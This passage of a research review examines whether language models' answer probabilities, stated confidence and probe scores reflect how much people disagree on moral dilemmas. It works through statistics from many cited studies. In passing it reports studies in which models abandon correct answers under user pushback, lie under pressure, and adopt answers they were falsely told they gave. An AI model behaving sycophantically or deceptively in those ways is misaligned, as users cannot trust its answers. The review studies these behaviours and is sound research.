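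It did bring most of them closer to human preferences on average. At the 10% rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer, seven moved further away and one stayed where it was. The distance fell from 0.703 to 0.550 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 1.808 to 1.300 for Qwen3-1.7B. The gains mostly held when the labels changed from "Case 1/2" to "Option A/B", but their size varied. For Llama-3.2-3B, the improvement shrank from 0.28 to 0.11.

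The distance is a comparison of nine numbers. For each dimension, the researchers estimated how much an attribute, such as being young, changes the chance that a character survives, averaged over all scenarios. They did this for people and for each model, and combined the nine differences:

distance = √(Σ (human effect − model effect)²)

The model effects came from a separate set of 10,000 mixed scenarios, in which the models wrote out their choices at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. The score therefore doesn't use token probabilities or individual cases.

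A model can have a distance of 0 on a dimension without matching the human shares in individual scenarios. For example, if 75% of people spare the child in each of 100 scenarios with a child on one side and an elderly person on the other, the effect of youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A model that always spares the child in 75 of the scenarios and always spares the elderly person in the other 25 has the same effect, so its distance is 0. But its entropy is zero in every scenario, and its probability of sparing the child always differs from the human share by more than 0.2.

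Kwon and colleagues attribute the better alignment to reduced overconfidence. The unchanged conditional entropy fits poorly with that explanation, and so does their example of Qwen3-8B. This model tended to save the smaller group without dropout but the larger group with it. Its distance fell from 1.796 to 1.335, at least partly because this preference reversed. Noise can also lower the distance simply by pulling exaggerated preferences toward zero. Such exaggeration is common, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, which cites a 2024 study by Takemoto. In that study, larger models' preferences resembled the human averages but were almost deterministic where people's were graded.

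In one small check of individual answers, three annotators judged 100 items, and the researchers compared the annotators' average choices with those of Qwen3-1.7B. Adding noise to the model through dropout reduced the mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263. However, if the choices are coded 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every item would give an error of at most 0.25, so the model with dropout was still no better than a guess that ignores the dilemma.

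### Comparisons on each case

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum for judging personal conflicts. The dataset has 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, the researchers sampled as many judgments from each model as there were from people, at a temperature of 1. They measured the gap on each dilemma as the absolute difference between the share of human judgments and the share of model judgments that called the behavior acceptable.

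Among single models, GPT models had the smallest average gap from human judgments, at 0.25, followed by Claude models at 0.28. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap for GPT models grew to about 0.34, and the models often gave one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Some of this growth follows from arithmetic, since a model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of 0.05 when people split 95/5 and 0.45 when they split 55/45. The wider gap therefore shows only that the models' answers don't spread out as people's do, not that the models reason worse about divisive cases. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap of 0.34, because two samples of 32 answers would differ by only about 0.10 on average if a model's probability matched a 55/45 split exactly. A model that answered at random would have come closer to the human split on these dilemmas than the GPT models did. The models might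 still rank the cases correctly, but an average gap doesn't measure that.

Making the answers more varied helped only a little. Drawing answers from a panel of all the models reduced the overall gap to 0.22 and the gap on the most divided dilemmas to about 0.30. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a given age and gender gave slightly worse results than the plain GPT models. Sampling moral values that people tend to cite on a topic and telling the model to use them worked much better, improving alignment by 64.3%, but this method gets its variety from human data.

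The models judged rewritten versions of the posts, while the commenters had judged the originals. Models train on Reddit and might remember the verdicts, so Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% that it did not trace back to the forum in any of three attempts. Details lost in rewriting could account for some of the gap.

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024), used token probabilities instead. Its two datasets came from Scruples, a 2021 project by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi. One contains 32,000 anecdotes from the same Reddit forum, and the other contains 10,000 pairs of actions, for which crowd workers chose the less ethical one. One pair compared posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry at a boyfriend for not trusting the speaker about her whereabouts. Eighty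 percent of the annotators chose the anger as less ethical. Mistral-7B assigned a probability of 95% to the piano post, and Zephyr-7B assigned it 98%. GPT-4o matched the majority's choice, but with a probability of 99.8%.

The study compared each item with the human annotations and reported average losses, mainly cross-entropy. As a baseline, a model that always answered 50/50 would have a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693, however people split.

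| Model, on pairs of actions | Cross-entropy before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| Always 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Before fine-tuning, all three small models did worse than a constant 50/50 guess. Fine-tuning on human judgments improved them, but only Llama ended up slightly better than that guess. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, had a cross-entropy of 0.669. Llama improved much more on the anecdotes, from 0.853 to 0.601, but the researchers had converted those votes into "right" or "wrong" by majority, so the lower cross-entropy may not mean a closer match to how the votes split. BERT and RoBERTa, two older and smaller models that the Scruples project had trained for the task, still had lower cross-entropy.

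### Indecision over kidneys

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. For each of 14 scenarios, the researchers asked each model 60 times and compared how often it chose each patient with how often people did. People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time. For the eight models reported, the rate ranged from 0.2% for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, apparently measured against each model's own majority choice.

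A second set of scenarios separated easy choices from contested ones. When one patient was better off on every relevant attribute, over 90% of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. In the contested scenarios, most models often disagreed with the majority of people about which patient to favor. Unlike overconfidence, this failure would not be corrected by recalibrating with a temperature, because a temperature never changes which answer has the higher probability.

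People could also express indecision directly by choosing to flip a coin. The models had the same option but rarely took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information" affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

Four open models became more willing to flip a coin after fine-tuning on 3,960 human decisions. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers fell on instances where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the instances where the person had been indecisive. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate. The figures are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, because both depend on how well a model predicts a single person's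 response. If a quarter of people were undecided on each case, a model that flipped a coin a quarter of the time would match the human shares and still miss 75% of the indecisive responses.

In a smaller comparison, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios and sorted the human and model shares into three groups: below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.6, and above 0.6. Each developer's best-matching model fell into the same group as the participants on 35% to 65% of scenarios, depending on the developer. These groups are too coarse to test calibration, because shares of 0.61 and 0.99 count as the same answer.

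The more informative part of the survey tested whether changes to a scenario shift model and human answers in the same way. The researchers altered scenarios by spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. They then correlated the change in the share of people choosing an answer with the change in the probability each model gave that answer. For the six models listed, the 18 correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. With 20 scenarios, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only three did. A larger survey of this kind would be a good test of answer probabilities, because comparing changes cancels out any constant lean toward one option.

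### What can distort an answer probability

A model may favor an option label regardless of the answer it stands for. Suppose a model's preference for calling Ana's lie acceptable is 0.4 in log-odds, which would give a probability of 0.60, but it also favors the label "A" by 2.0. The probability of "acceptable" is then 0.92 when it is option A and 0.17 when the options are swapped. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.54, which is too close to an even split. Averaging the log-odds and then converting to a probability recovers 0.60, provided the label bias is the same in both orders.

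*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes an extreme form of this problem on tasks with correct answers. A model's scores can collapse onto one label because of quirks in its output layer. Correcting the scores with a simple offset, fitted on a few unlabeled examples, can reveal whether the model had the ability to do the task. The paper recommends checking how often a model predicts each label before interpreting its accuracy. The same check makes sense for moral cases. For example, Senthilkumar and colleagues asked models to answer "Yes" for the first action and "No" for the second, so a general tendency to say yes would look like a moral preference for the first action.

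Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, combining three templates with two option orders, and averaged the results to account for the effects of wording and order. An average of 0.5 can come from a model that assigns a probability of 1 to one answer in three forms and to the other answer in the remaining three, or from a model that assigns 0.5 to each answer in every form. To distinguish these cases, they also report the average entropy within each form and a measure of consistency across forms. Both measures matter here because inconsistency across forms could easily be mistaken for sensitivity to human disagreement.

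High confidence doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Wang and Koch reworded 16 of their dilemmas in two ways, keeping the options and scale the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same most likely answer across all three wordings in 63% of the dilemmas and Qwen-3.7-Max in 60%, even though both were close to certain each time. The ranking of the dilemmas by average answer changed much less, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. Earlier text in the conversation can matter more than wording. When the researchers falsely told GPT-4o that it had previously given some other answer, it came to prefer that answer in 90% of trials, compared with 12% for GPT-5.4. This may have affected the kidney study, which kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation, as the human participants would have remembered theirs.

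Rescaling a model's probabilities over only the permitted answers can hide uncertainty. If a model puts 0.30 on "A", 0.10 on "B" and 0.60 on tokens that begin a reply such as "It depends", rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25 and discards the 0.60, which was the clearest sign of uncertainty. Kwon and colleagues avoided most of this problem, but only by starting the reply for the model. Studies that count free-text answers have a similar problem with refusals. If models refuse more often on divisive questions, dropping the refusals removes evidence on the questions where people disagree most.

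Reasoning creates a further problem because a model may settle on its verdict long before it writes the answer token. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), whose tests include everyday moral dilemmas, also found that models reach a decision well before they stop reasoning. The answer token then mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text. In an experiment with models that take both images and text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had a model answer, reason further and answer again. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1, though the model's accuracy had not improved.

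Reading the probability before any reasoning avoids this, but it may measure a different verdict, since *Think Before You Lie* also found cases where the immediate answer differed from the reasoned one. Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning off for their main results and report that turning it on made only a marginal difference. The alternative is to let a model reason from scratch many times and count the verdicts. If 60 of 100 attempts ended with "acceptable", the frequency would be 0.60, even though the probability of "acceptable" at the final token might be near 1 or near 0 in each attempt. The kidney study did this with two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Only 3.6% and 4.4% of their choices went against the majority, so even with repeated reasoning, these models' verdicts varied far less than people's did.

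## Stated confidence and stated estimates of disagreement

Researchers can find out indirectly whether a case divides people by sampling a model's verdicts many times. They can also ask the model directly how confident it is in its own judgment or how it thinks people would split. A few 2025 studies collected confidence ratings on moral questions, but mostly to compare models or conditions. Dillion and colleagues tested whether such ratings track human opinion and believe they were the first to do so.

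### Confidence on 144 moral scenarios

The human data came from 727 people recruited online, who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the 144 scenarios came from earlier psychology studies. The other half were new versions of these that changed something morally relevant, such as how much harm resulted or whether the person intended it. The models were unlikely to have seen the new versions in training. The standard deviation of the ratings measured how much people disagreed about each scenario.

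Three GPT models rated the same scenarios. The table shows how their stated confidence and their estimates of human disagreement correlated with the actual human standard deviation.

| Model's answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its own rating (1–7) | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Estimated standard deviation of human ratings | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| How much people would vary (1–7) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

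The negative signs in the first row mean that the models were less confident where people disagreed more. All nine correlations differ significantly from zero, and the newest model, GPT-5, had the strongest correlation in every row. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

Correlations of this size are useful for sorting many cases but of little use for judging a single one. Suppose a user picks two scenarios at random and guesses that people disagree more about the one on which GPT-5 is less confident. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.44 makes that guess right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 57% using GPT-3.5's confidence and 68% using GPT-5's estimate of the standard deviation. For a single case such as Ana's lie, using GPT-5's confidence to predict the human standard deviation is only about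 10% more accurate than using the average of all scenarios. Using its direct estimate is about 15% more accurate.

Asking directly about disagreement therefore seems to work better than asking about confidence, but the evidence for GPT-5 isn't conclusive. With 144 scenarios, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.30 to 0.56 for the strength of the confidence correlation and from 0.40 to 0.64 for the direct estimate. GPT-5's direct estimates also need recalibration. When its estimate was one point higher, the human standard deviation was on average only 0.28 points higher.

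The order of the questions may have helped the confidence ratings track human disagreement. The confidence question came last, so the model had already written its estimates of human confusion and disagreement when it answered. GPT-5 may have reported low confidence partly because it had just predicted a wide spread of opinion. Asking about confidence in a separate prompt would show how much of the −0.44 remains.

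Most of the scenarios were also probably less divisive than Ana's lie. The average human standard deviation was about 1.35, whereas her lie would have a standard deviation of 1.96 if 60 people rated it 2 and 40 rated it −2. A scenario with an average rating near the end of the scale has little room for disagreement. With an average of 3.8, for example, the standard deviation can't exceed 1.25. A model that is more confident when it gives extreme ratings would therefore produce a negative correlation, even if its confidence didn't indicate which of two difficult cases divides people more. A stricter test would compare scenarios with similar average ratings.

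### Disagreement and confusion

People's ratings can also vary because they find a scenario confusing. Dillion and colleagues had participants rate how confusing the scenarios were, both for their own 144 and for 60 from a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues. That study had reworded scenarios and concluded that language models don't simulate human psychology. Some of the reworded scenarios were very odd, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten."

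Across all 204 scenarios, people's confusion ratings correlated at 0.38 with the standard deviation of the moral ratings. The models' estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated with people's confusion ratings at 0.31 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. GPT-5 predicted confusion much better than it predicted disagreement, although a few absurd scenarios make confusion easier to predict.

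Confidence might therefore reflect unclear wording more than moral division. On the 144 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's confidence each correlated at −0.35 with human confusion. If the 0.38 correlation between confusion and disagreement also holds in this smaller set, removing the effect of confusion would only weaken GPT-5's correlation between confidence and disagreement from −0.44 to about −0.35.

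Confusion also helps explain Schröder and colleagues' result. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. After Dillion and colleagues accounted for confusion and the spread of human ratings, the gap fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, a real gap of that size could easily go undetected.

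### A poor warning of the model's own errors

Confidence was much less useful for predicting a model's own errors, which Dillion and colleagues defined as the distance between the model's rating and the average human rating. Higher confidence went with smaller errors for GPT-3.5 (a correlation of −0.21) but with larger errors for GPT-4o-mini (0.20). For GPT-5, confidence and error were almost unrelated (−0.02).

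This can happen even though the models tended to be less confident, and to make larger errors, on scenarios that divided people more. Both relationships are weak, and errors unrelated to disagreement can cancel out the link they would otherwise create between low confidence and large errors.

Suppose people rate stealing from a blind beggar −3 on average, with little spread, and Ana's lie 0.4 on average, with a wide spread. A model rates the theft −4 with a confidence of 7, and the lie 0.5 with a confidence of 4. The model is rightly less confident about the lie, which divides people more. But its error is 1 point on the theft and only 0.1 on the lie, so a user who double-checked only the low-confidence answer would miss the larger error.

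Something like this may have happened with GPT-5. Its ratings correlated at 0.97 with the human averages, but its mean squared error was 1.00, so it typically missed by about a point. It wasn't consistently too harsh or too lenient. Ratings that are too extreme at both ends of the scale would produce this combination, and many of the errors would then fall on clear cases, where a model is most confident.

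When GPT-5 was more confident in its own rating, its estimate of the full distribution of human ratings tended to be closer to the true distribution (confidence had a correlation of −0.39 with the total variation distance between the two). The relationship was reversed for GPT-3.5, at 0.28, and GPT-4o-mini showed none. The GPT-5 result may only mean that the distribution is easier to predict when most people agree.

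### Family values in 32 countries

Dillion and colleagues also used the International Social Survey Programme's questions on family and gender roles, which at least 1,000 people per country normally answer. They had GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B estimate the average answer to 36 multiple-choice questions, for each country and for all countries together, and state their confidence in each estimate. The data came out after both models' training had ended, but this was the survey's fifth edition, so the models may have learned from earlier editions.

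| Correlation of confidence with | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Human disagreement, by question and country | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| Human disagreement, by question, all countries together | 0.03 (n.s.) | −0.48 |
| Human disagreement, country averages | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Model's error, by question and country | −0.04 (n.s.) | −0.22 |
| Model's error, by question, all countries together | 0.35 | −0.39 |
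| Model's error, country averages | −0.42 | −0.29 (n.s.) |

Correlations marked "n.s." do not differ significantly from zero. Llama's confidence tracked disagreement at every level and modestly predicted its errors on individual questions. GPT-4.1's confidence was nearly useless for individual questions, and with all countries together, higher confidence went with larger errors. Yet GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answers correlated more strongly with the real averages (0.60 against Llama's 0.50 by question and country). A model can thus predict opinion better than another even though its confidence is a worse guide to which of its predictions are poor.

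The strongest correlation in the table, −0.71, comes from averaging 36 questions in each country. It shows that Llama stated lower confidence for countries where people disagree more on average, but not that it can identify the divisive questions within a country.

Model families may also use confidence scales differently. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) studied whether models can tell when they will fail to come up with a name, and concluded that reporting style depends on a model's lineage rather than its internal state. A rating of 6 from GPT-4.1 and a 6 from Llama may therefore mean different things.

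### Asking for the whole distribution

A standard deviation shows how far opinions spread but not how many people hold each one. Dillion and colleagues compared five ways to get a full distribution from a model:

- repeated sampling, in which the model gives a single answer 500 times at a temperature of 1
- stated proportions, in which the model writes down the share of people who would choose each answer
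- mean and standard deviation, in which the model estimates both and the researchers generate responses from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale
- expanded estimates, in which the model also describes the shape of the distribution, including any second peak
- a hybrid that averages the stated proportions with the distribution from the mean and standard deviation

The table gives the average total variation distance from the human distribution. A distance of 0.27 means that 27% of the responses would have to change to match the human distribution.

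| Model | Repeated sampling | Stated proportions | Mean and SD | Expanded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, moral scenarios | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini, moral scenarios | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, moral scenarios | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3-32B, moral scenarios | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1, family values | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
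| Llama-3.3-70B, family values | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Repeated sampling was the worst method for every model. On the moral scenarios, the models were asked for their own ratings, so the counts are a sampled version of the answer probabilities. Stated splits were clearly closer to human opinion than these sampled probabilities on the same cases. GPT-5's distance was half as large when it stated the proportions. Repeated sampling also did badly in the survey, even though the models were told to answer as one randomly selected participant. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same advantage for stated distributions in most general-purpose models on its behavioral science tasks.

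The method with the lowest total variation distance depended on the model. GPT-3.5 did best with a mean and standard deviation, GPT-4o-mini with the hybrid, and GPT-5 equally well with the hybrid and stated proportions. Qwen-3-32B also did best with a mean and standard deviation, but its expanded estimates were better by the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far responses have to move. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. For GPT-4.1, stated proportions had the lowest total variation distance and the hybrid had the lowest Wasserstein distance. The same was true of Llama with all countries together, but the hybrid was best on both measures when Llama answered for one country at a time. Giving two summary numbers may be easier for weaker models than giving nine shares that must add up to 1.

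The mean and standard deviation would be a bad choice for a case that splits people into two camps. Suppose 60 people rate Ana's lie 3 and 40 rate it −3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 2.9. Even if a model estimated both exactly, the resulting curve would put only about a fifth of the responses on 3 and −3, and most of the rest in between, where nobody answered. The total variation distance from the actual responses would be about 0.8. This method did well partly because few of the 144 scenarios are likely to be so polarized. For strongly contested cases, stated proportions are safer, if the model can produce them.

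Dillion and colleagues also had Llama play individual survey participants, using the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 500 real people from each country. The distance was 0.37 with all countries combined, better than repeated sampling but worse than any of the other methods. Llama's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the people it imitated, and its confidence in the imitation correlated only weakly with its errors (−0.14).

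### Certainty ratings on the trolley problem

A much smaller test shows that a single rating can be hard to interpret. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save five. Fifteen versions varied how the trolley could be diverted, such as by a lever, a bribe or a military order. The other 16 kept the lever but varied who was on the tracks, such as members of the user's family, faith or political party.

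The model rated its certainty at 8 or 9 out of 10 in all 15 versions that varied the method, averaging 8.33. In the versions that varied the people's identities, the average was 7.81, with three ratings of 6 and one of 7. The model was less certain about sacrificing someone from the user's own party or country to save five outsiders, but also about sacrificing a stranger to save five of the user's relatives, so reluctance to sacrifice the user's own group can't explain all the low ratings. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to be cautious about choosing between named groups.

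Eleven of the 31 replies never recommended an action. They set out the arguments and typically said that the decision depends on a person's values. Yet seven of these 11 replies gave a certainty of 8, and their average certainty as a group of 11 was 7.4, compared with 8.5 for the 19 replies that recommended diverting the trolley. It's unclear what an 8 means in a reply that makes no choice. It might refer to the quality of the arguments, or to the utilitarian answer that the reply described but did not endorse. Dillion and colleagues avoided this problem with a prompt that required a verdict first.

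Dasdan and colleagues kept only one reply per prompt, generated at a temperature of 0.5, so a rating of 6 might have been an 8 on another attempt. They did not test whether the difference between the two averages could be due to chance, and they had no human responses to compare with the ratings. They recorded the activity of the model's neurons from separate replies, so they can't link a rating to what was happening inside the model.

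According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Don't Ask* (2026) gets a finer measure by averaging all the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digit the model writes. If a model gives 8 a probability of 0.6, 9 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.1, its average rating is 8.1. In another case, the model might also write 8 but have an average rating of 7.4, and the written digit alone would not show the difference.

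### What a self-report can't show

Two explanations fit the correlation between GPT-5's confidence and human disagreement. The rating may reflect the internal state that produced the verdict. In that case, the model gives a low rating for Ana's lie because "acceptable" and "unacceptable" were nearly tied. Or the model may have learned from its training text that people argue about white lies to the dying, and so gives a low rating for any such case, even if it would give the same verdict every time.

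The second explanation is a problem for a user who wants to know how firm the model's verdict is, but not for one who only wants to know whether people disagree. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for problem-solving, where a model can be confident on a problem that the reference population finds hard. On factual questions, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

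Research on how well models predict their own behavior gives some support to the learned-knowledge explanation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, then measured how often they did. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behavior. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behavior better (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves did better still (0.35). The self-reports thus seemed to draw on general knowledge of AI assistants. The study covered behaviors such as sycophancy and lying under pressure, not confidence in moral judgments, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-5's ratings.

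Stated confidence can also appear to track individual cases when it only tracks their topic. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.31 between models' confidence on factual questions and how well known the subject was. This came entirely from the difference between famous subjects, which typically got confidence ratings of 5, and obscure ones, which typically got 3. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame and only weakly related to whether the model had known the fact (0.13). Similarly, models could give low confidence ratings for euthanasia and high ones for theft without their ratings reflecting which euthanasia cases are the most divisive. Researchers could test this with Dillion and colleagues' 72 pairs of original and rewritten scenarios, by checking whether confidence is lower for the scenario in each pair that people disagree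 about more.

Another test, suggested by Blandfort and Pawar's method, would be to ask GPT-5 how confident a typical AI model would be in its rating of each scenario. If those answers tracked human disagreement just as well, the correlation of −0.44 would be no evidence that GPT-5 was reporting anything about itself. A researcher could also make this comparison with a simple classifier that sees only the scenario's text. *Don't Ask* notes that such classifiers have reproduced several results that appeared to show introspection in language models.

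A more direct test would take scenarios that divide people equally and check whether GPT-5's confidence is lower on those where its own ratings vary more from sample to sample. Dillion and colleagues already have the data, because they collected 500 ratings of every scenario from each of the three GPT models.

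## Probe scores on moral questions

A model's activations can contain information about how close its own verdict was and about which topics are controversial. A probe's training labels determine which of the two it picks up. Most moral probes are trained on cases with one approved answer, so it is unclear what a small margin from such a probe means.

### What sets the size of a margin

Suppose a probe gives Ana's lie a margin of 0.4. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.60, which is also the share of people who accept the lie. Doubling the probe's weights and its constant gives a margin of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. This doesn't move the boundary or reorder the cases. The probe still sorts them into the same classes, so its accuracy can't show which probability is right.

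The fitting procedure does settle on a scale, but human disagreement plays no part in it. Logistic regression, the usual method, charges a case on the correct side of the boundary a penalty that shrinks as the margin grows and never reaches zero. If some boundary separates the training cases perfectly, larger weights always lower the total penalty, so the best weights are infinitely large. Perfect separation is common, since an activation vector has thousands of entries and a training set may have only a few hundred cases. Regularisation, an extra penalty on large weights, stops the growth. In a common form, the procedure minimises

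½‖w‖² + C × Σ log(1 + exp(−y·s))

where s is a case's margin, y is 1 or −1 depending on its label, and a smaller C means stronger regularisation. The right value of C is a matter of judgment. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, set it to 0.01 for their moral probes, while *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* used 0.5.

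A one-dimensional example shows how much C can change a probe's probabilities. In this example, respondents agree unanimously on 100 cases. The 50 acceptable acts all have an activation of 1, and the 50 unacceptable ones all have an activation of −1. With C at 0.01, the fitted weight is 0.40 and the probe gives each acceptable act a probability of 0.60. Raising C to 0.5 increases the weight to 2.8 and the probability to 0.94, even though the respondents' agreement hasn't changed.

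The order of the margins might still carry information. Ana's lie shares features with both the frauds in one class and the kindnesses in the other, so it could well fall between them. This is the best reason to expect a probe trained on clear cases to give contested ones small margins. But an act can also fall near the boundary because it is neither cruel nor kind, like buying a loaf of bread, which nobody objects to. A scenario in unusual wording may fall there because it resembles neither class. A case that divides people can get a large margin if its wording closely resembles the training examples of one class.

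### Labels that keep the disagreement

Majority labels can hide a lot of disagreement. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged which action was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas, and the majority judgment became the label. Each pair of annotators agreed on 65% to 69% of the dilemmas. If each judgment was a choice between two actions, about half the dilemmas must have been decided 2–1.

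Researchers can instead train the probe on the share p of respondents who accept the act, using cross-entropy loss. The loss is lowest when σ(s) equals p, so it penalises any margin s above or below ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 for a 60/40 split and 2.94 for 95/5. Treating each respondent's vote as a separate training example gives the same result, so researchers can also use cases with only a few votes. Regularisation still pulls the margins together, but researchers can choose its strength by checking the fit to human shares on held-out cases.

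Kohli found that training a whole model on the share of people who gave each answer helped it track disagreement about sentence pairs. No known study has fitted a probe to these shares on contested moral questions, or compared them with the margin of a probe trained on majority answers. Researchers have fitted probes to survey opinions and to the correctness of answers, but those are different tasks.

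### The moral direction

The closest thing to such a test is in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021). Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for a "moral direction" in BERT, an early language model, using a version tuned to produce one vector per sentence. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the resulting vectors varied most. That direction accounted for about 26% of the variation. They used a phrase's position along it as the phrase's moral score, scaled so that "kill people" got −1.

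The method fitted the direction without human verdicts, but the result depended heavily on the choice of verbs. Randomly chosen verbs gave a direction that correlated at best moderately with human judgments. To measure those judgments, 29 students and 234 people recruited online answered "yes" or "no" to 117 questions about actions. The human score was the share of "yes" answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. BERT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group.

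These are high correlations with graded human answers, but most of the questions were easy. A score can get a long way by putting greeting a friend at one end and harming people at the other. The paper itself notes that, among the good actions and among the bad ones, the scores were hard to predict. Some of its examples show what this means for disagreement:

| Phrase | BERT's score | Students | Online group |
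|---|---|---|---|
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A human score of 0.0 means an even split. The online group was evenly divided over a gun for self-defence, and the students were evenly divided over eating meat, but BERT's score was strongly negative for both. Almost everyone approved of helping old people, but BERT's score for it was close to neutral. The two groups also disagreed, so no single score could have matched both groups.

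The paper lists scores for 26 phrases, enough for a rough calculation. BERT's score correlates at 0.85 with the online group's. But the absolute value of BERT's score correlates at only −0.11 with how lopsided the online vote was, and at 0.19 with how lopsided the students' vote was. BERT's scores lean negative, and adding 0.28 to each, the amount that best fits the online votes, raises the −0.11 to about 0.3. None of these three correlations with lopsidedness reaches 0.39, the level needed to differ significantly from zero with 26 phrases. An internal score can therefore track which side people take while giving little indication of how divided they are.

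*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. With models tuned to represent whole sentences, the correlations with the original human answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. When the researchers averaged the token vectors of untuned models instead, most correlations were weak and several were negative. They found that the scores relied heavily on individual words and often mishandled negation. They warn that the direction comes from short, unambiguous phrases and probably works best on them.

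More recent work on larger models uses finer human labels, though these still don't show how people's answers split. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, scored 16,135 everyday actions on ten moral categories, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal, and fitted linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of 23 models. The best model's probes explained 26% of the variation in scores overall and 34% for care and harm. The researchers also tested whether actions that people found more typical of a category had activations closer to the average for that category's clearest examples. At each model's best layer, the rank correlation averaged 0.37 across models and never exceeded 0.55.

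Two problems with the targets make it hard to tell how discouraging these results are. Each target came from a single annotator, so some of the unexplained variation is noise that no probe could predict. Each also combined a rating of how good or bad the action was with a score for agreement. A mild rule that everyone accepts and a serious one that many people reject could have the same target, so even a probe that predicted the targets perfectly would not isolate disagreement.

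Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral theme. They compared the scores of posts with and without a label such as "care". This comparison shows whether a direction separates the two groups, but not whether annotators disagreed about the posts that scored near the middle.

### When two probes disagree

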